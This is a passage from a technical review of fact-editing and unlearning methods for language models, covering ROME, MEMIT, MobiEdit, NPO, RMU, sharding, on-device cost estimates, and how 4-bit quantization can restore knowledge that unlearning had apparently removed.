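which satisfies both edits, although the output for (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (−2, 1). Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, and the model then gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time. When they used ROME to insert the same facts one after another, it did so only 21 percent of the time. ROME also ruined the model's answers to unrelated questions, with accuracy falling from 27 to 0.9 percent. With MEMIT it stayed at 26.6 percent.

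MEMIT's advantage depends partly on having all the edits at the start. Corrections usually arrive over time, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods averaged only about 10 percent success after 1,000 successive edits. A user who expects to make many corrections is therefore better off keeping the original weights and a list of the edits, then applying the whole list to the original in one batch whenever she adds a correction.

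Two later methods are also designed to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that leave a sample of existing keys unaffected, as the first edit above did with (1, −1). WISE puts new facts in an additional feed-forward memory and routes relevant questions to it. This is unsuitable for removal because the old fact remains in the original weights, which WISE doesn't change.

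### MobiEdit on a phone

The update formula needs very little computation. Most of the computation goes into finding the value, which normally requires backpropagation. MobiEdit, the system by Lu and colleagues, uses forward-only estimation instead, so that a phone's NPU can run most of the computation.

Forward-only estimation suits this search better than it suits adapter training, because the value vector in Qwen2.5-3B, the model MobiEdit edited, has only 2,048 entries, while an adapter has millions. The search still took on average 20 times as many steps as backpropagation, so MobiEdit saves time in two ways.

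The first is early stopping. At regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, the software checks whether the model gives the new answer with enough confidence, and stops if it does. Some facts are much easier to insert than others, so stopping early reduced the average editing time by more than 40 percent. The second is a prefix cache. The random text in front of the name is the same at every step, so the software saves its activations and reuses them. These become slightly out of date as the edit proceeds, so the software recomputes them when the error stops falling. The cache saved another 20 to 30 percent.

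To save memory, MobiEdit stores most of the model as 8-bit or 16-bit integers. It uses floating-point numbers only for the value vector and the layer it edits, because small rounding errors there could spoil the edit. Floating-point calculations make up 0.89 percent of the total.

Lu and colleagues tested MobiEdit on two Xiaomi phones and a OnePlus 13. It needed 6.2 GB of memory, and an edit took 20 to 33 minutes depending on the phone and the dataset. Its success score was 80.1, which was 13.9 points below those of MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It scored 72.6 for locality and 51.4 for portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

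These results suggest that editing a 3-billion-weight model on a phone is possible, but the comparisons with other methods are unreliable. Lu and colleagues say that MobiEdit uses 7.6 times less memory, but their 46 GB figure for ROME comes from llm.c, training software that they describe as lacking memory optimisation. The other methods also ran on the phones' main processors, while MobiEdit ran on the NPUs, so part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware. Even with this hardware difference, MobiEdit was only 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast as ROME on the same phone, not 3.6 times as fast, as their summary says.

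Some of the times for the other methods look calculated rather than measured. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have identical times to the hundredth of a second, even though MEMIT edits several layers and ROME edits one. WISE takes almost exactly 2 or 2.5 times as long. Also, none of the phones had close to 46 GB of memory.

The energy figures are worse. The figures in the text differ from those in the table by a factor of 1,000, and even the larger ones are far too low for a chip that runs for 20 minutes or more. The claim that MobiEdit uses 14.7 times less energy is therefore unreliable.

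Apple's block-by-block method would be a better comparison. A 25-step search would take about seven and a half minutes at the speed Song and Tang measured for a model of the same size, and would use about a tenth of MobiEdit's memory. This estimate is rough because they trained adapters and didn't edit facts, but it suggests that avoiding backpropagation may save neither memory nor time.

Memory would also limit who can use MobiEdit. The test phones had 16 or 24 GB, and the 6.2 GB that MobiEdit needs is slightly more than iOS allowed a training app to use on a 12 GB iPhone.

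### Edits to a 4-bit model

Many on-device models store their weights at 4 bits, a lower precision than any used in MobiEdit. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, an edit that adds 0.03 to a weight will usually disappear when the software rounds the result.

Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, tried to avoid this by editing an adapter instead of the base weights. They trained an adapter for a 4-bit version of OpenLLaMA-3B on British financial documents, then used rank-one updates to insert facts such as the names of chief executives. Each update changes one of the adapter's small matrices, which has 51,200 entries, compared with 10.2 million in the base matrix that the adapter modifies.

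CACHE-UK also adjusts the strength of each edit. It strengthens edits about British finance and banking, which it identifies with a list of keywords. After every edit, it tests the model on facts that should not have changed. If the damage exceeds a threshold, it adds 1 to a running total called the degradation debt; otherwise it subtracts 0.5. It divides the strength of the next edit by one plus this debt, so a debt of 1 halves the strength.

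With every method Lakra and Feng tried, the model gave the new answer to the original prompt nearly 100 percent of the time. When they reworded the question, CACHE-UK succeeded 28 percent of the time and the other methods 12 to 22 percent. CACHE-UK's score for damage to other facts was about 55 percent, compared with 61 to 66 percent for the others. Lakra and Feng say that 28 percent is too low for real use.

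The evidence that CACHE-UK is better than the alternatives is also limited. Lakra and Feng tested only one order of edits and wrote their own versions of the competing methods, because the official ones don't support this kind of quantized model. They blame the low scores on 4-bit storage, but they did not run the same test at 8 or 16 bits, so the model or the financial questions could be the cause instead. They used data-centre graphics cards, so their speed of 450 edits per minute is weak evidence of how fast the method would run on phones.

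And because CACHE-UK edits only an adapter, anyone who unloads it will get the old answer back.

### How often an edit works in conversation

Many published success rates are much higher than a user would see. One reason is a testing shortcut called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola". When the software tests the second word, it gives the model "Horacio", even if the model would have started with another name. It also cuts off the reply at the length of the right answer, so nobody sees what the model would have generated next.

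Yang and colleagues compared this kind of test with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes its own reply and a second model marks it. When they corrected Llama 2 7B's wrong answers one edit at a time, the average success rate was 38.5 percent, compared with the roughly 96 percent typically reported in earlier tests. Two methods, including WISE, did especially badly. Models edited with WISE often gave the right answer and then added something false. ROME did better, with success rates of 58.5 percent on Llama 2 and 69.1 percent on Llama 3 8B.

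Another lenient test checks only whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case. After 1,000 edits with a method called MEND, the model scored 51.5 percent on that test but produced the new answer without the old one only 1.8 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues argue that a model may give the new answer without having learned the new fact, because the edit may only have linked the subject's name to the new word. They tested nine methods with 2,000 edits each, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete a sentence saying what her native language is *not*. If the model had learned the new fact, it should not have answered "English". These are the results for MEMIT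 on Llama 3.

| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

Researchers also tried editing in statements that something was *not* the case. After these edits, Llama 3 still gave the negated word as the positive answer 81.5 percent of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

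This is good evidence of a shortcut on three of the datasets, but Liu and colleagues overstate it by saying that every method collapses on all four. On the fourth, Wiki-CounterFact, the new answer rarely appeared after "is not". Language models can also handle negation badly without any editing, and the main results don't include the unedited models for comparison.

Their second test avoids negation. They gave Qwen2.5 a statement containing the new fact and asked whether it was true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT scored 93.4 percent when the model had to produce the new answer, but only 37.3 percent when it had to judge the statement. On Wiki-CounterFact, all nine methods scored between 13 and 19 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the edited models were mostly calling the new fact false. They may tend to answer "false", or the old fact may still have influenced them.

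Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) defend editing in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They say that older tests were unfair because models had to complete a sentence without a chance to reason first. They edited models with ROME and MEMIT and then, in an ordinary chat, asked questions that combined the new fact with something the model already knew. For example, if an edit moved Lind to Bergen, they might ask which county she lives in.

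Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for factual accuracy after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 before. A second model graded the answers, and human graders largely agreed with it. Most answers were either entirely right (56.7 percent) or entirely wrong (24.2 percent). When the edited model was right, it had usually recalled the new fact and then reasoned from it.

So editing can be a reasonable way to correct a fact in a capable chat model. It may work less well on phones, because the smallest and weakest model that Ye and colleagues tested scored lowest. Most editing software searches for the value with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces vectors unlike any that the model normally uses. In their tests, reducing the rate to 0.01 made models edited with MEMIT less likely to give the new answer to the wrong questions.

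### What an edit leaves behind

Removing an address from a model requires changing more than the answer to one question, because an edit changes the output for one key and other keys can still lead to the old address. In the small matrix, the key (1, −1) kept its output because it was at right angles to the edited key. That is desirable if the key belongs to a neighbour, but if it belongs to a nickname or a description of the same woman, the model will still give her old address.

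Rewording the question can bring back the old answer. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, ROME's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 58.5 to 41.1 percent when they rephrased the question. A wrong answer isn't always the old answer, but someone looking for the address can try as many wordings as they like.

Another way to get around an edit is to reverse the question. Meng and colleagues explain that ROME's edits work in only one direction, because the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle as the subject. An edit to where Marta Lind lives therefore doesn't change the answer to "Who lives at 14 Hill Street?", which needs its own edit with the address as the subject.

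Related facts can also reveal the address. A model might still contain information about which school is opposite Lind's house, or where her husband lives. The reasoning that helps a chat model use a new fact could also help it infer the old address from such clues.

The edit can also change answers that should have stayed the same. Ye and colleagues used MEMIT to edit facts in models, then asked the models other questions about the same subjects. In 70 to 75 percent of cases, the models gave the answer from the edit a higher probability than the right one. If an owner changes Lind's city to Bergen, the model might also give "Bergen" as the name of her employer.

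Removing the address by editing therefore means finding and editing every name, wording, reverse question and related fact that leads to it. These edits concern the same few people and places, so their keys are likely to overlap, and each edit may partly undo earlier ones.

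## Removing a person's data or a whole subject

Editing is impractical when someone wants to remove more facts than they can list, such as everything a model has learned about a client or about a whole subject like the production of nerve agents. Unlearning methods start from a collection of texts instead of single facts. Retraining without those texts is the most reliable method, but it is practical for users only when the affected part of the model is small. Other methods adjust the existing weights, with less certain results.

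### Deleting and retraining an adapter

The translator whose adapter learned from three years of email can remove her client's data exactly. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W₀ of the base model:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that training changes only B and A, while W₀ stays fixed. If she deletes the adapter, she is left with exactly the model she downloaded, so nothing from the emails can remain in it. She then trains a new adapter on the other emails, which would take about 4.7 hours on an iPhone 17 Pro by the earlier estimate.

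The new adapter has to start from fresh values, because starting from the old one's values would carry over what it had learned. She also has to delete backups, copies saved during training, and any model file she merged the old adapter into. Finally, she has to remove any passages about the client from other people's emails, or the new adapter will learn from them.

This works only if the client's data went into the adapter and nowhere else. *Unified Parameter-Efficient Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) addresses the same case. If the client has a public website, the base model may have learned about him from there.

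Deleting a local model is also not enough if the device took part in federated learning. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send a server the changed weights instead of the data. The server combines these weights into a new shared model. Google has used this method to improve next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, according to *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026). If a user deletes everything on her phone, her data still influences the shared model. Only the server's operator, who never had her data, can remove that influence.

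### Splitting the training data

Retraining the whole adapter for every request takes a lot of time if requests are frequent. Sharding reduces the work by dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards, and training a sub-model on each. To remove a text, the owner retrains only the sub-model that learned from it. If the translator had divided her emails equally among ten adapters, a removal would take about 28 minutes instead of 4.7 hours.

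*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a variation called S³T, which trains different layers of one adapter on different slices of the data, one after another. To remove a text, the software switches off the layers trained on its slice and all the layers trained later, because those also depend on the earlier slices. No immediate retraining is needed. With five slices, a request that affects slice 3 leaves two of the five trained parts, and one that affects slice 1 leaves none. It therefore makes sense to train first on the data people are least likely to withdraw.

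Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!*, built a sharding system called CAUSE for small devices that keep learning from new data. If such a device stores only the newest version of each sub-model, it has to retrain from the beginning to remove data. CAUSE also stores older versions, so it can restart from one trained before that data was added.

1. It groups the training data by the person who supplied it, so that a request usually affects only one shard.
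2. It trains a sub-model on each shard and then deletes 70 percent of the sub-model's weights, choosing the least useful ones. This is called pruning, and it leaves room to store more versions.
3. When the storage is full, it overwrites old versions in an order based on the Fibonacci sequence, which keeps a mixture of old and recent ones. This required 7 percent less retraining than overwriting them at random.
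4. It gradually reduces the number of shards, because a sub-model that learns from more data is more accurate.
5. When a request arrives, it finds the last version from before the unwanted data, retrains from there and deletes every version that learned from the data.

Xia and colleagues tested CAUSE on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras, with 100 simulated users and 2 GB for the sub-models. After ten rounds of training and removal, CAUSE had retrained on 9.23 percent as many images as SISA, the best-known sharding method, a reduction of about 91 percent. The paper's summary wrongly gives 9.23 percent as the improvement in speed. CAUSE also used 66 to 83 percent less energy than the other exact methods. The comparison favours CAUSE, though, because SISA has no strategy for choosing which old versions to keep.

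Using more shards reduces retraining but also accuracy, as these results for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories show.

| Shards | Images retrained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 586,482 | 71.6% |
| 2 | 288,546 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 147,698 | 69.3% |
| 8 | 76,568 | 62.5% |
| 16 | 67,732 | 60.7% |

Using four shards avoids about three quarters of the retraining, with a loss of about two percentage points. Going from eight shards to sixteen saves little more retraining.

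Storage limits would not prevent someone from using the same scheme with language-model adapters. A pruned sub-model in these tests took up about 30 MB, so around 66 fit in 2 GB. An adapter with 15 million weights stored at 16 bits each is also about 30 MB.

Combining the sub-models would be harder. In CAUSE, they vote once on each photograph's category, but a language model generates an answer one token at a time. If ten adapters all contributed to every token, generation would be up to ten times slower. The translator could avoid this by keeping one adapter for each client and loading only the one she needs.

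### Training a model to forget

No user can retrain a modern base model from scratch. If the information is in the base weights, the remaining option is approximate unlearning, which usually means training the model to lower a combined loss. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, give the standard form:

$$L = L_f + \alpha L_r$$

The forget loss L_f is high when the model still reproduces the forget set. The retain loss L_r is high when the model makes errors on the retain set, and α is the weight on the retain loss.

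The simplest forget loss comes from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. Training normally makes each token of a text more probable, given the tokens before it, and gradient ascent makes it less probable:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here D_f is the forget set and x_t is the token at position t. Used alone, this loss can ruin a model, because the logarithm of a token's probability has no lower limit and training can always lower it further. For example, when the probability falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2.

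Gradient ascent also changes the model faster as the model forgets. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the gradient for the right token's score is 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. The gradient therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as the probability falls from 99 percent to 1 percent.

Most of the tokens in a text about Marta Lind are ordinary words such as "lives" and "the", and the model uses the same weights to write every other text. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that models lose the ability to write properly when the learning rate is high or training goes on too long. In one case, an attempt to remove knowledge of Elon Musk also damaged what the model knew about Mark Zuckerberg.

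Gradient difference adds the retain loss, which counteracts the damage during training, but only for the kinds of text in the retain set. The forget loss still has no lower limit, so the user has to decide when to stop.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) addresses this by comparing the model with its original version. The formula that Fang and colleagues give for it simplifies to

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

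Here p is the probability that the current model gives to a passage y after a prompt x, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The loss can't fall below 0, and β controls how soon the method eases off. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods are identical. As the passage becomes less probable, the factor approaches 0. Fang and colleagues say this makes training more stable.

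How soon the push fades depends on the length of the passage, because r is the product of the changes in all its tokens. These values are for a 256-token passage with β at 0.1, a common setting.

| Average probability of each token, compared with the original | Factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.007 |

NPO would have almost stopped suppressing this passage while each token was still 80 percent as probable as before. With β at 0.01, the factor at that point would be 0.72. Long passages therefore need a smaller β, or software that divides by the passage's length.

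NPO has a reputation for being slow and using a lot of memory. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) attributes the slowness to creating a reference model, a second copy with the original weights, during training. On a phone, a second copy of a 3-billion-weight model would take at least another 1.5 GB.

But the formula uses only one number from the original model for each passage, and that number never changes, so the software can run the original model over the forget set once, save the results, and train without a second copy of the model.

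NPO doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. *ShadowBench* includes a Qwen3 model that had apparently unlearned Elon Musk through NPO. When a question required the model to connect several facts about him, it identified him by name.

On a small device, the user would normally remove knowledge by training an adapter, which can be less effective than changing all the weights. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), an unlearning method called gradient difference performed much worse with an ordinary LoRA adapter than with full training.

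*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a different kind of adapter, a matrix placed after the feed-forward part of selected layers. The matrix starts as the identity, so it changes nothing at first, and a projection then limits its effect on the model's internal representations of the retain set.

*LUNE* (2025) claims to remove information effectively with an adapter, but unloading the adapter restores the old model, as with CACHE-UK. To make the removal permanent, the owner has to merge the adapter into the base weights and delete the original file.

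### Removing a whole subject

Nobody can collect every text about a subject, so a subject's forget set is only a sample. The removal method must also change the model's answers to related questions that are not in the set. One approach is to disrupt the model's internal processing of the subject instead of lowering the probability of particular sentences.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does this by changing the activations in a few layers. For a text about the subject, it pushes them towards a random vector u, multiplied by a constant c. For other texts, it keeps them close to their original values:

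$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\lVert a(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\lVert a(x) - a_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here a(x) denotes the current activations, a₀(x) the original model's activations, and D_r the retain set. Later layers then receive meaningless input whenever the subject comes up.

RMU is fast but can use a lot of memory. *RA²* (2026) compares methods on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, using the same batch size and text length. RMU took 34 seconds and used 36.5 GiB of memory, while gradient ascent took 102 seconds and used 17 GiB.

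The extra memory probably comes from keeping the original model loaded to calculate a₀(x). As with NPO, the software could calculate and save these values in advance. For one layer of Qwen2.5 3B, they take about 1 MB per 256-token passage, so 40 retain passages would need about 40 MB of storage.

Fang and colleagues criticise RMU for choosing its layers by trial and error. Their method, KUDA, uses causal tracing to find feed-forward layers that matter to the unwanted knowledge. It then pushes the activations for that knowledge away from their original values. Before applying each weight update, it removes most of the component that would affect the retain set. They report that KUDA removed nearly all the target knowledge and reduced general performance by 1.7 percent on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by 3.1 percent on MUSE, which uses news articles and books.

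The choice of texts still limits what these methods can remove. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning a subject in one language doesn't necessarily remove it in others. An English-only forget set is therefore a poor choice for a model whose users also speak Norwegian. Methods also have trouble with chains of facts, because removing one fact often leaves the others.

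### Changing weights without a long training run

Some methods calculate a change directly or train only briefly. One is the damping method that Cho and colleagues adapted for small devices. It measures the importance of a weight by computing its gradient on the data, squaring it and taking the average. If I_f is the importance for the forget set and I is the importance for all the data, the method multiplies each selected weight by

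$$\min\left(\lambda\,\frac{I}{I_f},\ 1\right)$$

where λ sets the strength. For face recognition, λ is 0.1 and the method selects weights for which I_f is more than 50 times I. A weight with a ratio of 100 therefore shrinks to a thousandth of its old value.

This could help users who don't have the training data. The provider can compute I once after training, and the device then needs only the stored values and the forget set. But I has one value for every weight, so storing it at 16 bits for a 3-billion-weight language model would take 6 GB, four times the size of the 4-bit model.

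Cho and colleagues also designed a processor for their version, FiCABU, and tested it on a prototype with an 8-bit image classifier. They compared it with the original damping method running on a similar processor without the special circuits.

| | Photographs in 20 groups | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forgotten class, before → after | 96.4% → 1.2% | 97.7% → 0% |
| Accuracy on the other classes, before → after | 97.0% → 93.1% | 98.1% → 98.0% |
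| Energy compared with original damping | 6.48% | 0.13% |

The large saving for faces comes mostly from stopping early, because changing the last layers was enough. The energy figures are based on power estimates for a chip design, so they don't measure a phone's energy use.

*CLUE* (Sayyed, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) removes a whole class from an image classifier without a retain set. The method is meant to make the network treat pictures of that class as if its training data had contained nothing like them.

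1. CLUE makes two copies of the network, a fixed teacher and a student that it will change.
2. It gives the student a picture from the unwanted class and gives the teacher the same picture with heavy noise added.
3. It trains the student to match the teacher's confused answer. A second loss lowers the student's scores for all classes on that picture.
4. It changes only the weights that matter most to the unwanted class.

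The last step provides much of the protection for the model's other knowledge. In a test on a small network, leaving out this step reduced accuracy on the remaining training pictures from 96.6 to 56.4 percent.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer with 8 GB of memory, CLUE was 33 times as fast as retraining and used 25 times less energy. It needed 2.6 GB of memory for the larger of the two networks tested there. The two figures for its savings over a competing method are unreliable, because the paper's summary gives 68 percent for power and 90 percent for time, while the text gives 68 percent for speed and 90 percent for energy.

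CLUE did less well on faces, in a test that did not use the Raspberry Pi. After it removed one person, accuracy on new pictures of the others was 76.3 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for a network retrained without that person. This is a large loss for a home camera that must still recognise the rest of the family.

Of existing systems, CAUSE, FiCABU and CLUE come closest to unlearning on a personal device, but all their published tests used image classifiers. Those tests don't show that a phone can remove knowledge from a language model, where forgetting is harder to define.

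Other fast results have the same limitation. *ADE* (2026) calculates a removal in about 4 seconds on a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti, but it works on world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), damping took 2.5 minutes on an RTX 3090, compared with 5.4 minutes for gradient ascent and 70 minutes for full retraining. That network was small enough to retrain in about 3 GB of memory.

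For language models, *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* reports a method called ROCR that takes 21 seconds on an A100. It uses a rank-one edit, like ROME's, to redirect the model from an unwanted concept to a harmless one, so it may have the same weaknesses as other edits.

### An estimated run on a phone

No one seems to have published timings for unlearning in a language model on a phone, but the training speeds that Song and Tang measured on an iPhone 15 Pro Max allow an estimate. Suppose a user wants the model to forget 40 passages and retain 40 others, each 256 tokens long, and training goes through all of them five times. Each passage takes one step per round, consisting of a forward and a backward pass, so the total is 80 × 5 = 400 steps.

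| Model and method | Steps | Time per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, backpropagation | 400 | 9.09 s | 1 hour |
| Qwen2.5 3B, backpropagation | 400 | 17.96 s | 2 hours |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, forward-only, 10 times the steps | 4,000 | 5.47 s | 6 hours |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, forward-only, 100 times the steps | 40,000 | 5.47 s | 61 hours |

For the smaller model, NPO would add less than two minutes to this, the time needed to compute the original probabilities of the 40 forget passages. A forward-only step contains two forward passes, so each pass takes about 2.7 seconds.

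The estimate is rough, because it relies on short tests of ordinary adapter training, and heat could double the time. A newer phone could be much faster. At the speed of the long runs on an iPhone 17 Pro, the same 102,400 tokens would take about 19 minutes with a 3-billion-weight model and use about 8 percent of the battery. The estimate also assumes that five passes are enough. If a test can still extract the address from the model, the user has to continue training or start again with different settings.

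*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports how long it took to train an adapter to remove one target on RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. Gradient ascent took about 8 minutes, NPO took about 15, and training the model to refuse questions about the target took 2. Some methods needed more memory than one card had, so the team split the model across several.

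### The texts a user needs

A user who wants to remove something from a downloaded model rarely has the data it was trained on. She has the original texts for a personal adapter, but to remove something from the base weights she has to build both the forget set and the retain set herself.

The retain set should include people and subjects close to the one she is removing, because the model's knowledge of them is most at risk. To remove Marta Lind's address, she might include passages about Lind's neighbours, other people called Marta and the town where Lind lives, along with ordinary text on unrelated subjects. But 40 passages cannot represent everything the model has learned, and the retain loss does not measure damage to the rest.

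She can also use the original model to generate some of the retain set before the removal starts. The aim is to keep the model's behaviour the same, so its own answers are suitable even if some of them are wrong. Some methods compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with those of the original model. If she is training an adapter, the software can get the original probabilities by switching the adapter off for one forward pass, without loading a second model.

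The forget set creates a privacy problem because the user has to write down the address to remove it. She needs it in several forms, such as a statement, an answer to a question and a sentence that starts with the street. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* notes that published timings leave out the considerable work of preparing these texts. Copies of the texts can end up in backups, training logs and temporary files. She should turn off automatic backups for the folder that holds them and delete its contents after testing, which also requires the address.

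Refusal training avoids this, because its examples contain only a question about Lind and a refusal, but it leaves the address in the weights.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes RELOAD, another option that works without the forget set (the data to be deleted). The gradient for all the training data is the sum of the gradients for its parts. If someone saved this total at the end of training, subtracting the gradient for the retained data gives the gradient for the deleted data. RELOAD then takes one gradient ascent step and trains on the retained data.

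A person who downloads a base model has neither the saved gradient nor the retained data. The translator could have both for her adapter, but then she could also retrain the adapter and be certain of the result. RELOAD is therefore more useful to providers that have deleted someone's data and still need to remove its influence from their models.

An unlearning adapter can reveal what its owner wanted to hide. If she shares it for use with a public base model, anyone can compare the model's answers with and without it. Answers about Lind will stand out because they change most. Sharing only the merged model doesn't prevent this if people can still download the original.

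According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, current methods can't handle removals that arrive one after another. For each new request, the owner could go back to the original weights and remove everything in a single run, as with edits. She can download these weights again if the model is open-weight, but she would have to keep the private texts about everyone she has already removed.

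## Keeping the removal when the model is compressed

Knowledge removed from a model can return when the model is compressed to run on a phone. Most unlearning methods change weights stored at 16 bits, and quantization then rounds those weights to 4 bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this rounding can bring back most of what a model had apparently forgotten.

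### How rounding cancels a change

The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits, and Δ is the step between neighbouring allowed values. The maximum is over the group of weights that share a scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.4, the step is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.4 / 128 = 0.003125 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes one of the weights from 0.112 to 0.116.

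| Precision | Step | 0.112 becomes | 0.116 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 bits | 0.003125 | 0.1125 | 0.115625 |

At 4 bits, both weights become 0.10 and the change is gone. At 8 bits, they stay different.

A change smaller than a whole step can survive, so Zhang and colleagues are a little too strict when they say it must exceed one. For example, a change from 0.123 to 0.127 crosses the boundary at 0.125, so the stored value jumps from 0.10 to 0.15. If the weights are spread evenly, the chance that a change this small crosses a boundary is its size divided by the step, which here is 0.004/0.05, or 8 percent.

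Real changes are far smaller than 0.004. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared the weights of Llama 2 7B before and after unlearning with gradient difference. About 83 percent of the weights were identical, and the average change was 0.00003. After both versions were quantized with one scale for each matrix, 99.94 percent of the weights matched at 4 bits and 99.00 percent at 8 bits. The steps in the example above would give almost the same percentages.

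This explanation does not easily account for the 8-bit result, because unlearning usually survives at 8 bits even though 99 percent of the weights come out the same with or without it. A likely reason is that the few weights that cross a boundary move by a whole step, so the average change is about right at either precision. At 4 bits, far fewer weights make much larger jumps, so the average change is less accurate.

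### How much comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each in three versions. The first did nothing to protect the model's other knowledge, the second added ordinary training on the retain set, and the third penalised the model for changing its predictions on that set. They used both parts of the MUSE benchmark. The forget set consists of BBC articles in the news part and the Harry Potter novels in the books part, where the retain set comes from a fan wiki about the novels.

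One test gives the model the start of a passage from the forget set and scores, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matches the real text. These are the scores for the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matching predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
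| NPO, training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, matching predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The removals held at 8 bits. At 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models could again reproduce most of what the original model could reproduce at 4 bits. The retrained model's score hardly changed, so the rounding was restoring knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

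Averaged over both datasets, models unlearned with the four protected methods retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge in full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. The 83 percent figure seems to be relative to the original model at 4 bits, which had already lost some knowledge through rounding. For gradient ascent with matched predictions on the novels, for example, Zhang and colleagues report 89 percent (75.6 divided by 85.3), but the figure would be 76 percent relative to the full-precision original.

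The choice of baseline matters when comparing papers. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13 to 54 percent for the news articles, apparently by dividing the same scores by those of the full-precision original. Dividing by the 4-bit original's scores would change the 54 percent to 92 percent.

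GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used quantization methods, use sample text to reduce rounding errors, but this did not help keep the removal. On the news articles, both gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the sample text is general, often from Wikipedia, and unrelated to the forget set.

After gradient ascent without protection, the model still scored 0 at 4 bits, but only because the method had ruined it. It also scored 0 on questions about the retain set.

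Rounding can also undo the damage unlearning does. With gradient ascent and matched predictions, the score on the retained news articles rose from 23.1 in full precision to 45.8 at 4 bits. Compression normally makes a model slightly worse, so if an unlearned model improves after compression, the unlearning has probably failed.

### Small changes and large ones

Unlearning methods make small changes to a model's weights because larger ones would damage its other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that three popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. The retain loss makes the changes even smaller. Small changes are more likely to disappear when the model is compressed to 4 bits.

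Their remedy, SURE, uses learning rates 5 to 20 times higher than that maximum. To limit the damage, it changes only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set, at most about a tenth of them. When they added SURE to gradient ascent with matched predictions, the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4, and the score on the retain set fell from 51.3 to 35.5.

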